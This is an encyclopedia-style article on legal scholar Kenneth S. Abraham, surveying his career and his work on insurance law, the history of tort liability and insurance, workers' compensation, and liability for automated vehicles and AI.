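# Kenneth S. Abraham: his career and his work on tort law, insurance and automated vehicles

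## Education, law practice and teaching career, 1967 to 2026

Kenneth S. Abraham (born 1946) is an American legal scholar who works on insurance and on tort law, which lets people harmed by another's wrongful or risky conduct sue for compensation. He has taught at the University of Virginia School of Law since 1983. His best-known books are *Distributing Risk* (1986), on the theory of insurance law, and *The Liability Century* (2008), a history of tort law and insurance. In 2019, he and Robert Rabin of Stanford proposed that manufacturers of self-driving cars pay for injuries arising out of the cars' operation. These cars raise insurance questions because insurers pay most of the money after a crash, and the rules that decide which insurer pays assume that somebody was driving.

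### Who pays after a car crash

Suppose Ben glances at his phone, runs a red light and hits Ann's car, breaking her leg and crushing a door. She can sue Ben for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. American law students learn the parts of her case as duty, breach, cause and harm. Ben owed her a duty to drive carefully, he breached it, the breach caused the crash, and she suffered harm. If Ben had been driving carefully and the traffic signal had malfunctioned, her claim against him would fail.

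Ben will rarely pay much himself because he has liability insurance, also called third-party insurance. His insurer hires a lawyer to defend him and pays what he owes Ann, up to the policy limit. Temple Law describes liability insurance as the "backbone and close companion of the tort system" in the course description for *LAW 0549*, its insurance law class.

Ann does not have to wait for Ben's insurer. Her health insurer pays the hospital and her collision cover pays for the door. Both are first-party insurance, which pays for the policyholder's own losses. Her health insurer and Ben's insurer may therefore both cover the same broken leg. Mark Geistfeld of New York University argues in an abstract in Insurance Law Review's *Archives* (2026) that when the defendant is a business, this duplication considerably raises the total cost of compensating injuries, and that the public pays for it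 through higher prices.

If Ben had instead braked in time but the brakes had failed, Ann would do better to sue the carmaker under products liability, which covers harm caused by a defect in a product's manufacture, design or warnings and applies to both makers and sellers. If a brake part left the factory cracked, the maker faces strict liability, meaning it is liable whether or not it took reasonable care. Ann still has to prove the defect. If she blames the design of the whole braking system, she will usually need engineers to testify that a safer design was feasible, which makes the case slow and expensive.

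No-fault compensation removes most of this argument. In a state with a no-fault scheme for car accidents, Ann claims on her own insurer, which pays her medical bills and some of her lost wages without proof that anyone was at fault. In exchange, she can sue Ben only if her injuries meet the statute's threshold for seriousness. Workers' compensation involves a similar bargain. If Ann was driving a delivery van for her employer, the employer pays set benefits and she gives up most tort claims against the employer, though she may still sue Ben. That scheme reflects the broader idea of enterprise responsibility, that a business whose activity creates a risk should pay for the resulting injuries.

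Lawsuits are also supposed to prevent accidents, and the usual explanation is that people and firms take more care when they must pay for the harm they do. Nora Freeman Engstrom and Lisa Qian argue that suits also reveal hidden risks, push organisations to learn and prompt regulators to act. Their article, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Engstrom & Qian on How Tort Law Drives Change* (2026), draws on settlement agreements, internal corporate records and nearly ninety interviews. If they are right, a no-fault scheme that does away with lawsuits loses both the financial incentive and these other effects, which its designers would have to achieve some other way.

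In the final version of the example, Ben is no longer driving, and the car is a highly automated vehicle (HAV), meaning one at Level 4 or 5 of the scale published by the engineering society SAE International. An HAV drives itself without needing a human to take over, though a Level 4 vehicle can do so only under certain conditions. Ann has no driver to accuse of carelessness, and to win against the manufacturer she would have to prove a defect in the vehicle's hardware or software. Under Abraham and Rabin's scheme, Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility (MER), a fund paid for by manufacturers would compensate bodily injuries arising out of the operation of HAVs without proof of a defect.

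### From Indiana to Virginia

Abraham graduated magna cum laude from Indiana University with an A.B. in 1967 and entered Yale Law School that autumn. His first-year torts professor was Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic analysis of law who later became dean of the school and then a federal appeals judge.

Calabresi was about to publish *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). The book starts from the premise that a society does not want to prevent every accident at any price, since it would have to give up driving and much else. Accident law should instead reduce the sum of the cost of accidents and the cost of avoiding them. Calabresi described three ways to do this. The law can make accidents fewer and less severe, for instance by putting the cost on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. It can lessen the burden of the accidents that still happen by spreading each loss over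 many people or over time, as insurance does. It can also limit the expense of running the system itself, including lawyers and courts. A rule that serves one of these goals may interfere with another.

In an abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *New article on the role of tort law by Judge Calabresi*, Calabresi describes a revival of the view that tort is purely private, a way for injured people to be compensated or to get back at those who injured them. He contrasts this with the "public" view that tort is part of a country's legal, political and economic structure. Abraham has long asked which person or pool of insured people should bear a loss, a question that belongs to the public side of this debate.

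He was not yet set on an academic career. *Titan of Torts Awarded Prosser Prize from AALS*, Noah Coco's profile in Virginia's law student newspaper, reports that Abraham took a year out of law school for active duty with the Army Reserve to avoid being drafted for Vietnam, which explains why he finished the three-year degree only in 1971. He then joined a two-person firm in Hackensack, New Jersey, where for two years he drafted wills, handled property sales and took on small personal injury cases.

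Torts had been Abraham's favourite first-year subject. Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland took him on as a visiting assistant professor in the spring of 1974 and, according to Coco, happened to need someone to teach torts. Later that year he moved to the University of Maryland, where he rose from assistant to full professor and wrote on medical malpractice, an area in which doctors' liability is hard to separate from the price of their insurance.

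The University of Virginia School of Law's *Curriculum Vitae* for Abraham lists him as a visitor in 1983–84 and a professor from 1984, which is why accounts of his arrival differ by a year. He held two endowed chairs between 1988 and 2006, and has been David and Mary Harrison Distinguished Professor of Law since 2006. He has remained at Virginia except for a term as a visitor at Harvard in the fall of 2003. His courses have included first-year torts, mass torts, environmental liability and complex insurance litigation.

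### Insurance disputes, arbitration and the Restatements

Abraham has worked for much of his career on the kinds of disputes he writes about, as an expert witness since 1982, consulting counsel since 1987 and an arbitrator since 1992. Most of this work concerns coverage, meaning whether a policy pays for a given loss. For example, a company may have to clean up polluted ground, and its insurer may argue that the policy does not cover pollution. Large sums can depend on a few words in the policy. In September 2002 Abraham gave a deposition in the litigation between insurers and the leaseholders of the World Trade Center over whether the two aircraft strikes of 11 September 2001 were one insured event or two.

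FedArb, a firm that supplies arbitrators, states in its profile *Kenneth S. Abraham, Professor* that he has been heavily involved in hundreds of coverage matters. He has also advised clients on what insurance to buy and whether to make a claim. This work has let him see policies when they are bought, whereas a scholar who works only from appellate decisions sees them after a dispute has begun. His publications closely follow his practice. He published a book on environmental liability insurance in 1991, four years after he began as consulting counsel, and articles on "mega-coverage" litigation and on dividing a settlement among several insurers in 1997 and 1998. In 2003, after a decade as an arbitrator, he co-wrote "The Lawlessness of Arbitration".

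Between 1992 and 1997 Abraham arbitrated more than 100 claims, in the United States and in Europe, over the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive device that injured many of its users. Lawsuits had bankrupted its maker, and a trust had taken over the claims. Each was brought by a woman seeking damages for her own injuries. In his insurance coverage work the parties were mostly companies arguing over contracts, but here he decided individual injury claims against a limited fund. Any large compensation scheme has to organise this kind of work.

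Abraham is also paid for consulting, which readers may want to consider when he writes on how courts should interpret insurance policies. The University of Virginia School of Law document lists about two dozen proceedings in which he gave evidence, including suits by Utah, South Dakota and South Carolina against the oil company BP, but it omits confidential matters and does not identify the side that called him. Neither that document nor FedArb gives his fees. His advice on buying insurance and making claims suggests that at least some of his clients were policyholders rather than insurers.

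Outside the classroom, Abraham has also worked for many years with the American Law Institute (ALI), the body of judges, lawyers and professors that publishes the Restatements, influential summaries of American law. He began in 1986 as an associate reporter on its study of enterprise responsibility for personal injury. The ALI elected him a member in December 1990, and from 1996 to 2018 he sat on its Council, the governing board that debates each draft. As an adviser, he also criticised drafts written by the reporters for successive parts of the third Restatement of Torts, covering products liability, physical and emotional harm, economic harm and medical malpractice.

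He was more involved in the Restatement of the Law of Liability Insurance, which he recommended to the ALI and worked on as senior adviser from 2010 to 2018. "It wouldn't have happened without my pushing to get it going," he told the University of Virginia School of Law as his time on the Council was ending, though he gave the reporters most of the credit. Tom Baker of the University of Pennsylvania, the project's reporter, described him as a constant source of guidance on its substance. Asked what he had found most interesting in his years of meetings, Abraham said it was watching experienced judges think through legal problems, which law professors seldom get to do.

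### Textbooks and honours

Many American lawyers know Abraham first as the author of *Insurance Law and Regulation*, a casebook that collects edited court decisions with commentary and questions. He wrote the first five editions alone, from 1990 to 2010, and Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota then joined him. The eighth edition, *Insurance Law and Regulation, Cases and Materials* (2025), reprints four standard-form policies in full so that students learn to read the contracts themselves. It also covers the COVID-19 pandemic, the opioid litigation and generative AI.

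Michelle Boardman (2026) warns students in *Insurance Law*, her George Mason University syllabus, that the book's writing between the cases "is not fluff". Her first class uses the book's opening pages and a worksheet on two problems that every insurer faces, adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection means that people who expect losses tend to be the most eager to buy insurance, and moral hazard means that people tend to take less care once they have it.

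The publisher says the casebook has reached more than one hundred law schools. This seems to be a running total, because a FedArb profile written when the fifth edition was current gives a nearly identical number for the period since 1990. The figure is a good measure of the book's spread over thirty-five years, but not of how many schools assign it now.

Abraham's other text, *The Forms and Functions of Tort Law*, is for beginners. First published in 1997 and now in its sixth edition (2022), it explains the rules and policies covered in a standard torts course, in chapters that students can read in any order. The University of Virginia School of Law, announcing his 2024 Prosser Award, called it a basic text for first-year students across the country but gave no sales or adoption figures.

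The torts section of the Association of American Law Schools gives the Prosser Award for lifetime contributions to scholarship, teaching and service in the field. The award is named after William L. Prosser, whose treatise shaped American tort law in the twentieth century, and its earlier winners include Calabresi. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences had elected Abraham a fellow in 2009. The academy's entry, *Kenneth S. Abraham*, gives the reason as his mastery of insurance law and practice, which he brought to "the most troublesome questions of modern tort law".

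### Position in 2026

On 5 June 2026, forty years after *Distributing Risk* was published, the Insurance Law Center at the University of Connecticut held a symposium in Hartford in Abraham's honour. UConn School of Law's *2026 Symposium Announcement* listed Calabresi, whose class Abraham had first attended nearly sixty years earlier, as keynote speaker and Rabin as a panellist on how tort law and insurance intersect. Jay Feinman notes in *The Purposes of Insurance Law Revisited* (2026) that he presented the paper at the symposium. His version is dated 2 September 2026 and appears to be the only symposium paper in circulation so far.

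Abraham, who turned 80 in 2026, still holds the Harrison chair and still publishes. That spring, the Insurance Law Review carried an essay he wrote with Catherine Sharkey of New York University. They predict that fears about whether insurers can cover liability for AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. It is less certain whether he still teaches. *Kenneth Abraham*, theCourseForum's page of student ratings, lists no course after Insurance in the spring of 2025, but it also omits the first-year torts class he was teaching in the fall of 2023.

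## Distributing Risk and the theory of insurance law, 1981 to 2025

### Insurance law before 1986

When Abraham began writing about insurance, few American legal scholars were interested in it. Insurance affected almost every household and business, but he observed in *Judge-Made Law and Judge-Made Insurance* (1981) that its intricacies mystified most lawyers as well as laypeople. Some scholars had already attempted to theorize about it. Spencer Kimball published an essay on the purposes of insurance regulation in 1961, and in 1970 Robert Keeton found a pattern in court decisions that had looked inconsistent. Stempel (2002), in *Lachs v. Fidelity & Casualty Co. of New York*, called insurance case law before Keeton's article "something of a backwater".

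Abraham wanted to bring insurance law into the mainstream of legal thought, and his first book, *Distributing Risk* (Yale University Press, 1986), was the fullest attempt. Anyone who designs an insurance scheme must decide how much of a loss each person should bear alone and how much the group should share. Abraham treats this decision as one case of a wider American conflict between individual responsibility and collective risk sharing. In the first part of the book, he applies economic analysis and moral theory to insurance law and considers how well equipped courts, state legislatures and insurance commissioners are to make it. In the rest, he addresses specific problems, including whether insurance can make toxic waste disposal safer, how insurers should classify risks, and what happens when several policies cover the same loss.

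In the second chapter, Abraham identified three purposes of insurance law: economic efficiency, the fair distribution of risk, and equitable relations between insurer and insured. These can conflict. For example, charging a woman with an inherited disease the full expected cost of her treatment may be efficient but still distribute the risk unfairly. Abraham did not think any single theory could settle such conflicts, so he proposed a method he called "intuitive pragmatism", in which judges and lawyers use all three purposes to develop rules and decide cases. A weakness of the method is that it does not rank the purposes, so two judges can apply it faithfully and disagree.

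Feinman considers this analysis the mainstream view among insurance law scholars today, a generous assessment in a paper written to celebrate Abraham's career. He adds that although Abraham rejected a single theory, patterns emerge when courts apply the purposes he identified, including a persistent tension between insurance as a contract with a company and insurance as a community sharing its risks.

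### Risk classification

That tension is clearest in pricing. In *Efficiency and Fairness in Insurance Risk Classification* (1985), Abraham describes two intuitions that most people share. One is that customers with different expected losses should pay different prices. The other is that insurance is a way for a group to bear its members' losses together, and the more finely an insurer sorts the group, the less its members share.

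Suppose an insurer covers 100 low-risk drivers, whose losses average $100 a year each, and 100 high-risk drivers, whose losses average $300. Ignoring expenses, the insurer breaks even by charging everyone $200 a year. Each low-risk driver then pays $100 more than her expected losses, and each high-risk driver pays $100 less than his, so the extra from each low-risk driver covers the shortfall on one high-risk driver.

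Some low-risk drivers will accept this, because people will often pay more than their expected loss to avoid the chance of a large one. But suppose half of the low-risk drivers think $200 is too much and leave. The insurer now collects $30,000 from the remaining 150 drivers and pays out $35,000. It has to raise the premium to about $233, which gives the other low-risk drivers more reason to leave. If they all do, the premium reaches $300 and the subsidy is gone. The drivers who left may have no insurance, even though many would have paid $120 for it. A rival insurer that can tell the groups apart will speed this up by offering low-risk drivers insurance at $120.

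This is adverse selection, and insurers sort people largely to prevent it. Sorting can also encourage care. If low-risk drivers pay $100 a year and high-risk drivers pay $300, a high-risk driver who moves into the low-risk group by driving better saves $200 a year. She would save nothing if everyone paid the same premium.

The extent of adverse selection in practice depends on whether people can give up their insurance. Abraham (2013), in *Four Conceptions of Insurance*, accepts that writers have sometimes exaggerated adverse selection but maintains that it exists. Virtually every state, however, requires drivers to carry liability insurance, and states keep a "residual market" for those whom ordinary insurers turn away. When premiums in that market fall short, insurers share the deficit and may pass it on to their other customers. Safer drivers therefore subsidise riskier ones and cannot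 legally drive uninsured to avoid doing so.

In *Distributing Risk*, Abraham distinguished three kinds of concern about whether sorting is fair, as opposed to efficient. "Accuracy-equity" concerns are about how well a premium matches a person's expected losses. Classification is never exact, so a careful nineteen-year-old pays for the accidents of careless ones. "Control-causality" concerns arise when a person cannot change the trait, or when the trait predicts losses without causing them. "Suspect variable" concerns apply to traits such as race and sex, which many people think insurers should not use even if the statistics are sound.

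American law reflects these concerns only in part. Hawaii bars car insurers from using race, age, sex, credit rating and several other traits, and a 2008 federal statute bars health insurers from using genetic information. Insurers remain largely free to base prices on things people can control, such as their accident record. Abraham sees in this a rough principle that everyone should share at least some risks that nobody chose, but he does not think it settles every case. He suggests that sex-based pricing might be acceptable in life insurance and annuities, because it helps women when they buy life insurance and hurts them when they buy annuities.

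### The reasonable expectations rule

In his 1981 article, Abraham examined why courts so often sided with policyholders against the apparent wording of the policy. The usual explanation was an old maxim that judges read an ambiguous document against the party that drafted it. But judges often seemed to go looking for ambiguity, and a sceptic could conclude that they simply favoured policyholders over wealthy insurers. Some courts had begun to say openly that they were honouring what the policyholder could reasonably expect the policy to cover, and Abraham took that reason seriously.

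In a well-known case, a Minnesota creamery had a burglary policy that paid only if the burglars left visible marks of forced entry on an outside door or window. The thieves left none. Although the policy's wording was clear enough, the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled for the creamery in 1985, reasoning that a business buying burglary insurance would not expect its cover to depend on whether the burglars left such marks.

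The argument for the rule starts from how people buy insurance. Abraham points out that insurers offer their standard forms take-it-or-leave-it, and that customers usually receive the policy weeks or months after paying for it. They could not have relied on terms they had never seen. In his experience, even the insurance specialists at large companies are often unfamiliar with many of the terms in their employers' policies. If courts enforced every clause as written, they would hold people to many terms they had not knowingly agreed to.

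The argument against it is that when a court extends one creamery's cover, it in effect rewrites the policy for every customer with that clause, and insurers will charge for the addition. Some of those customers would have preferred narrower cover at a lower price, but a court hearing one dispute has no good way to find out how many, or what the wider cover would cost. Insurers also need to predict what they will owe, which is harder if courts may not enforce clear wording.

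Abraham's position is more moderate than the title of the 1981 article might suggest. In *A Theory of Insurance Policy Interpretation* (1996), he wrote that a court applying the rule to clear language disregards that language rather than interpreting it. Three years later, in *The Expectations Principle as a Regulative Ideal*, he called the rule a minor doctrine because most state courts had rejected or ignored it, but he thought the principle behind it was very important. Courts that reject the rule still read some ambiguous clauses in the policyholder's favour and allow her some rights that the policy does not give. He thought the tension between insurers' need for predictability and policyholders' lack of information was healthy, and did not expect either concern to prevail.

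### Four conceptions of insurance

By 2013 other scholars had tried to settle such disputes by redefining insurance. On one view, a policy is a kind of product, so courts might treat a bad clause as a defect. Abraham identified four of these conceptions and tested each against existing insurance law.

The dominant conception of insurance is that it is a contract, so the policy's wording governs. Abraham thinks this is the most accurate account of the law, and says that most of his own work takes it for granted. But it fits poorly with how people buy policies and with the rules that courts have added. One of those rules, which no ordinary reading of a policy would produce, applies when a liability insurer rejects a reasonable offer to settle within the policy limit. The insurer must then pay all of any later judgment, including the part above the limit.

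Others compare insurance to a public utility, an essential service whose terms and prices the state should control. The comparison works fairly well for car liability insurance and for health insurance, especially since the Affordable Care Act of 2010 required health insurers to accept all applicants. It works badly for most other kinds, where insurers compete on price and can turn customers away.

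The comparison with a product appealed to Abraham more, and he thought it described insurance for ordinary consumers better than contract did. He doubted that courts could use it. His main example was a common clause in home insurance under which the insurer pays the full cost of replacing a house only after the owner has rebuilt it. Daniel Schwarcz, later his co-author, had argued that the clause was meant to stop owners from burning down houses they wanted to leave, and that a narrower clause would do. Abraham suggested that it might also serve to discourage wasteful rebuilding, which other policyholders would otherwise pay for. An owner who must rebuild first will usually need a loan, and a bank will not lend the full cost if the new house would be worth less than that. A court would have to decide which purposes counted before it could call the clause defective. Even the product conception's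 two main supporters disagreed about the creamery's burglary clause, which Schwarcz thought acceptable and Jeffrey Stempel did not.

The last conception treats insurance as a form of government. Insurers influence who can drive or practise medicine in a hospital, and they protect people against misfortune much as a welfare state does. Abraham asked whether they should then owe policyholders something like due process. For example, an insurer that suspects fraud but cannot prove it might refuse the claim on another arguable ground that it would not raise against a customer it trusted. Insurers are generally free to do this, although it would be improper for a government agency. In more than thirty years of studying insurance law, Abraham had never seen a case challenging the practice. He noted that most honest policyholders might prefer to leave insurers this freedom, since fraud raises their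 premiums.

He concluded that none of these descriptions can replace a moral or political choice. Saying that insurance resembles government, for example, does not settle whether the government should be egalitarian or libertarian. Moncrieff (2013), in *Obamacare and the Competing Conceptions of Insurance*, found the classification useful for explaining why the two sides of the health care debate talked past each other, though "not without its flaws". *Whose Conception of Insurance?* (2013), a response in the same law review's online pages, objected that Abraham had paid too little attention to brokers, who help decide which policies people buy.

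### Can insurers make people safer?

If insurers can govern their customers' behaviour, lawmakers might use insurance to prevent harm as well as to pay for it. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue make this case in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), arguing that in some areas insurers are better than government at collecting information about risk and could create better incentives for safety. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they add that government regulators are not paid for performance, while an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money.

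Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven regulatory activities of insurers, including risk-based pricing, loss prevention services, research and contact with public regulators. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2016) reports that some American towns shut down their police forces after insurers withdrew cover. This shows that insurers have power over their customers, but closing a force is a drastic remedy and provides little evidence that insurers improve policing where it continues.

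Ben-Shahar and Logue credit Abraham with the term "surrogate regulation", but he had long had doubts about the idea. In 1988 he argued that adverse selection and moral hazard kept environmental liability insurance from working efficiently. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), he and Schwarcz extended these doubts into a general argument. They accept that insurance is an excellent way to spread losses and compensate victims. They also accept that insurers fight moral hazard, for instance by making customers pay part of each loss, but they object to counting those efforts as a gain in safety.

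Whether insurers appear to make a factory safer depends on the starting point for comparison. Suppose an uninsured factory has expected accident losses of $100,000 a year. Once the factory is fully insured, its managers take less care and the figure rises to $130,000. The insurer then adds a deductible and regular inspections, which bring it down to $110,000. These measures cut expected losses by $20,000, but the factory is still more dangerous than it was without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz call this damage control, and they think insurers' measures against moral hazard almost always achieve no more than this.

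Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites Abraham and Schwarcz when summarising sceptics' examples of what makes regulation by insurance difficult. Insurers have underpriced risks to win business from rivals and failed to coordinate with one another. Some have encouraged customers to complete checklists or hide information, which may reduce lawsuits without reducing accidents.

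Trout thinks the sceptics and their opponents have mostly been exchanging examples, since nobody disputes that insurance sometimes reduces harm, so he tries to identify when it does. One promising case is a firm that could cause far more damage than it could pay for. Such a firm has little financial reason to worry about the damage beyond its means, but an insurer that would have to pay for that damage does. Trout concludes that insurance could make the leading AI developers more careful about catastrophes, but only if the government required the right kind of cover. He works for a company that insures AI and has an interest in the answer, though he states that the company did not fund the research.

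The disagreement matters because lawmakers and activists have proposed compulsory insurance for gun owners, police forces and others. If Abraham and Schwarcz are right, such laws may help victims get paid but are a poor substitute for safety rules. That view is compatible with Abraham's recent optimism about AI, because insurers could cover AI losses without making AI any safer. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that insurers will cover those losses, and expect specialised AI policies to grow like cyber insurance, which is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

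### Back to the policy itself

Abraham's more recent theoretical work returns to the contents of the policy. The *Michigan State Law Review* invited him to write its 2025 "Visionary Article in Insurance", *The Legal Architecture of Insurance*. In the abstract, posted by the torts scholar Christopher Robinette, he compares policies to blueprints. He traces their design to the history of American insurance, especially the standard forms it produced. He then connects the principles courts use to interpret policies with the gaps in what insurers and buyers each know at the time of sale.

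He applies this analysis to the World Trade Center claims, on which he had given evidence in 2002, and to overbroad exclusions, which are clauses that rule out more than they need to. The creamery's burglary clause is a good example. An insurer has a sound reason to avoid paying for thefts by a customer's own staff, and requiring visible marks is an easy way to screen them out, but it also defeats the claim of a customer whose burglar left no trace.

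## The Liability Century and the history of tort and insurance, 2008 to 2026

### The liability-and-insurance spiral

In *The Liability Century* (Harvard University Press, 2008), Abraham asks how much tort liability would exist if nobody had sold insurance against it. He argues that tort law and liability insurance developed together and that each expanded the other. He compares them to a binary star, two stars held in orbit by each other's gravity.

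Abraham calls the process a "liability-and-insurance spiral". Suppose homeowners have no liability insurance. A visitor who falls through a rotten step has little reason to sue, since few owners could pay a judgment. Insurers then begin selling homeowners liability cover. Lawyers take visitors' cases because there is money to collect, and judges become more willing to hold owners responsible because families will no longer lose their houses to pay a judgment. Owners now have more to fear from lawsuits, so they buy more insurance, which makes further claims worth bringing.

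Liability and insurance would rise together whether insurance encouraged courts to expand liability or, more simply, courts expanded it for reasons of their own and insurers followed, so the rise alone cannot show which happened. A better test is whether courts treated defendants differently according to whether they were likely to have insurance, and sometimes they did. *The Chicken and the Egg* (Scales 2008), a review of the book, points out that when courts in the 1960s began letting family members sue one another, they did so first for car accidents. Some courts let people sue a charity only if it has liability insurance. These distinctions are hard to explain if insurance had no influence on the courts.

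In an interview with the University of Virginia (2008), Abraham said that tort law came first in some cases and insurance in others. Scales reads him as arguing that insurance made new liability acceptable to courts that would otherwise have been creating rights nobody could collect on. Abraham does not claim that judges usually had insurance consciously in mind.

### The first liability policies

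Liability insurance reached the United States only in the 1880s, centuries after tort law began, partly because there had been little liability to insure against. Fear of moral hazard was a lesser obstacle. The Supreme Court weakened that objection in 1886, when it upheld a shipping agreement that gave a negligent carrier the benefit of its customer's property insurance. Courts accepted liability insurance outright within a decade of the first policies.

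Claims then rose faster than the population. In Boston, only a dozen suits in 1880 alleged careless driving of horse carriages, but in 1900 there were 1,400 negligence claims over the city's new electric streetcars. Scales takes this as strong evidence for Abraham's argument, because a streetcar company could pay and most carriage drivers could not. But the company might have been able to pay without insurance, and streetcars may have hurt more people. The figures suggest that victims sue defendants who have money. It is reasonable to infer that insurance attracts lawsuits in the same way, but the figures do not show this directly.

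Early insurers also wrote into their policies a right to control the defence and settlement of any suit. They therefore managed tort litigation as well as financing it, a role Abraham examined more closely in later work.

### Workers' compensation

Abraham calls workers' compensation "the original tort reform". Around 1900, a worker who lost a hand in a factory machine had to prove that his employer had been negligent. Even then he could lose if he had been careless himself, if a fellow worker had caused the accident, or if a court decided that he had accepted the job's known dangers. These defences made suing unattractive. But Social History Portal's *Origins of Workers' Compensation*, a review of an economic history of the reform, notes that so many cases ended in settlement that the system may have worked quite differently from how economic studies of law describe it.

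Workers could have insured themselves. Many bought cheap life insurance from door-to-door salesmen, but disability insurance, which would have been more useful to most of them, came mainly from fraternal societies and in small amounts. Abraham attributes this largely to adverse selection and moral hazard. Insurers sorted workers only into crude classes, so a careful worker would have paid for the accidents of others in his industry and had reason not to buy. Insurers also had trouble telling whether a man at home with a bad back was still unable to work, which a fraternal society could check more easily.

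Legislatures eventually required employers to provide the coverage. *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States* dates the first workers' compensation law to 1908, for certain federal civilian workers, and reports that most states had such laws by 1920.

Under the bargain, employers could no longer argue that they were not at fault or use the defences that had defeated so many claims. They had to pay for injuries that no one could have prevented and for many that the worker's own carelessness had caused. In return, they were protected from negligence suits by their employees and the risk of a large jury verdict. Their total liability was still considerably greater than it had been under the old tort law.

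Under workers' compensation, workers gave up the chance of full damages, since the benefits replaced only part of their lost wages and paid nothing for pain. But the scheme was cheaper to run. Injured workers received about 68 cents of every dollar spent on their claims, up from about 55 cents under the tort system.

Workers also seem to have given up some of their pay to cover much of the insurance. Reformers had promised that the price of goods would cover the cost of injuries, but Abraham found that wages fell as employers paid the premiums. In effect, the law made workers buy disability insurance through their employers.

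The effect on safety was uneven. Accidents seem to have fallen mainly at unionised firms, although any employer who must pay for more injuries should try harder to prevent them. In coal mining, accidents rose by 20 per cent. Miners bore more of the insurance cost than other workers, so mine owners had less reason to spend money on safety, and the prospect of benefits may have made some miners less careful. Abraham adds that preventing accidents was not a major aim of the reformers. This history is consistent with the doubts he and Daniel Schwarcz later raised about using insurance to make people safer.

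Others have been more critical of the bargain. *Recasting the Workers Compensation Grand Bargain* reviews the history *Injury Impoverished* for Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors discuss recent scholarship. The reviewer observes that workers care as much about losing an arm as landowners do about losing land. The reviewer adds that during the COVID-19 pandemic, many states seemed comfortable leaving some workers with no remedy under either workers' compensation or negligence law.

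### From cars to 11 September 2001

By 2008 Americans were paying about $110 billion a year for car liability insurance, roughly three times the combined cost of medical malpractice and products liability. Less than half of the system's spending reached injured people, and about a third of accident victims got nothing from it because nobody else had been negligent. Reformers proposed no-fault schemes modeled partly on workers' compensation, but Abraham argues that tort law limited their imagination. They set benefit limits so low that no-fault tended to repeat one of tort's main failings, paying too much for minor injuries and too little for serious ones.

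Abraham traced the recurring complaints about medical malpractice suits largely to the way Americans pay for health care. Malpractice premiums came to about $16 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of the $2 trillion the country spent on health. But doctors received only about 15 per cent of that spending. If they paid all the premiums, they spent about 5 per cent of their revenue on them, and they could not quickly raise their fees when premiums jumped. Falling interest rates and tax changes caused much of the jump in the 1980s. Doctors and insurers responded by asking for limits on lawsuits, which could not affect either cause.

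Abraham found the weakest fit between liability and insurance in products and environmental law. In a famous 1944 opinion about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued for strict liability, partly because manufacturers could insure against injuries and spread the cost. Abraham points out that the insurance Traynor relied on largely did not exist yet. By the time other courts took up the idea in the 1960s, many victims had health insurance of their own. Insurers did develop products cover, but they had to set premiums years or decades before some injuries appeared, a problem lawyers call the "long tail". By 2003 businesses were paying 32 per cent of commercial liability losses themselves.

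Homeowners' insurance is a better example of insurance leading tort law. Few people would buy liability cover alone unless they expected to need it, so insurers combined it with the property insurance that mortgage lenders increasingly required. Millions of people acquired liability insurance this way. Abraham connects this to the wider duties that courts placed on property owners, to changes in the standard of care for children and to the decline of family immunity.

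The book's last case is the fund that Congress created for victims of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The fund paid families without requiring proof of fault if they gave up most lawsuits. It deducted life insurance and similar benefits from its payments, though courts in ordinary tort cases often ignore them. If two families suffered the same loss, the one that had bought life insurance could receive less from the fund. Abraham uses such choices to show that anyone who replaces tort law has to decide which of its rules to keep. Tort accounts for about 8 per cent of the benefits paid in the United States for injury, illness and death.

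Scales admired the book's even tone in a field full of polemics. He thought it repeatedly showed that supposed tort problems were really insurance problems, and found the central thesis "mostly convincing" if read modestly. But he doubted that insurance had much to do with the end of family immunity, which he linked more closely to changing attitudes to women and the law of sex discrimination. He also thought courts had limited claims for emotional harm because they doubted it was a real injury, not because liability policies were written around bodily harm.

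His point about businesses is harder to answer. While courts were expanding the liability of individuals, they were also expanding the liability of companies, many of which could pay without insurance. Something other than insurance must therefore explain part of the change.

### Growth before the "explosion"

Abraham returned to the chronology of tort liability in *Rethinking the Development of Modern Tort Liability* (2021), written with G. Edward White, a legal historian at Virginia. They show that payments to victims and premiums for liability insurance grew exponentially between 1920 and 1970, by some measures much faster than afterwards. This differs from the usual account, in which tort law was quiet for much of the twentieth century and "exploded" around 1970, though Abraham and White accept that legal doctrine changed little in the middle decades.

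They attribute part of this growth to liability insurers' duties to defend their policyholders and to accept reasonable settlement offers, both of which courts confirmed and extended in those years. Suppose a driver has $10,000 of cover and the victim, whose claim might bring $30,000 at trial, offers to settle for $9,000. An insurer that refuses may have to pay the whole $30,000, so it has reason to settle. Lawyers learn that such claims produce money and bring more of them, and drivers respond by buying more cover.

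The growth in payments does not by itself show how much these duties mattered, because Americans also acquired tens of millions of cars over the same fifty years. The claim that doctrine stood still is also questionable. Marquette Law School's *A Social History of Tort Law* (2022) describes states in this period gradually abandoning the rule that victims could not recover damages if they had been careless themselves.

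### How judges present change

Abraham and White's book *Tort Law and the Construction of Change* (2022) examines how judges explain new liability. Its main idea is "cloaking", in which a court creates a new rule in response to social pressure but presents it as an application of old ones. Abraham told the University of Virginia School of Law that neither politics nor legal rules alone adequately explain what judges do in torts cases.

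Around 1900, courts awarded damages for deliberately inflicted emotional distress only alongside some other wrong, such as assault. The growth of psychology then made Americans take emotional harm more seriously, and more women were travelling alone by train, where other passengers sometimes harassed them. William Prosser's treatise helped courts to recognise a separate claim by grouping it with battery, assault and false imprisonment, which let judges treat the new tort as related to ones that were centuries old. Abraham and White give a similar account of privacy.

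Sharkey (2023) praised the idea in *Dynamic Tort Law* and added her own example. In 2003 a federal appeals court extended the old tort of conversion, the wrongful taking or use of property, to an internet domain name. The court denied that it was creating new duties and cited a California decision that had refused to extend conversion to cells taken from a patient.

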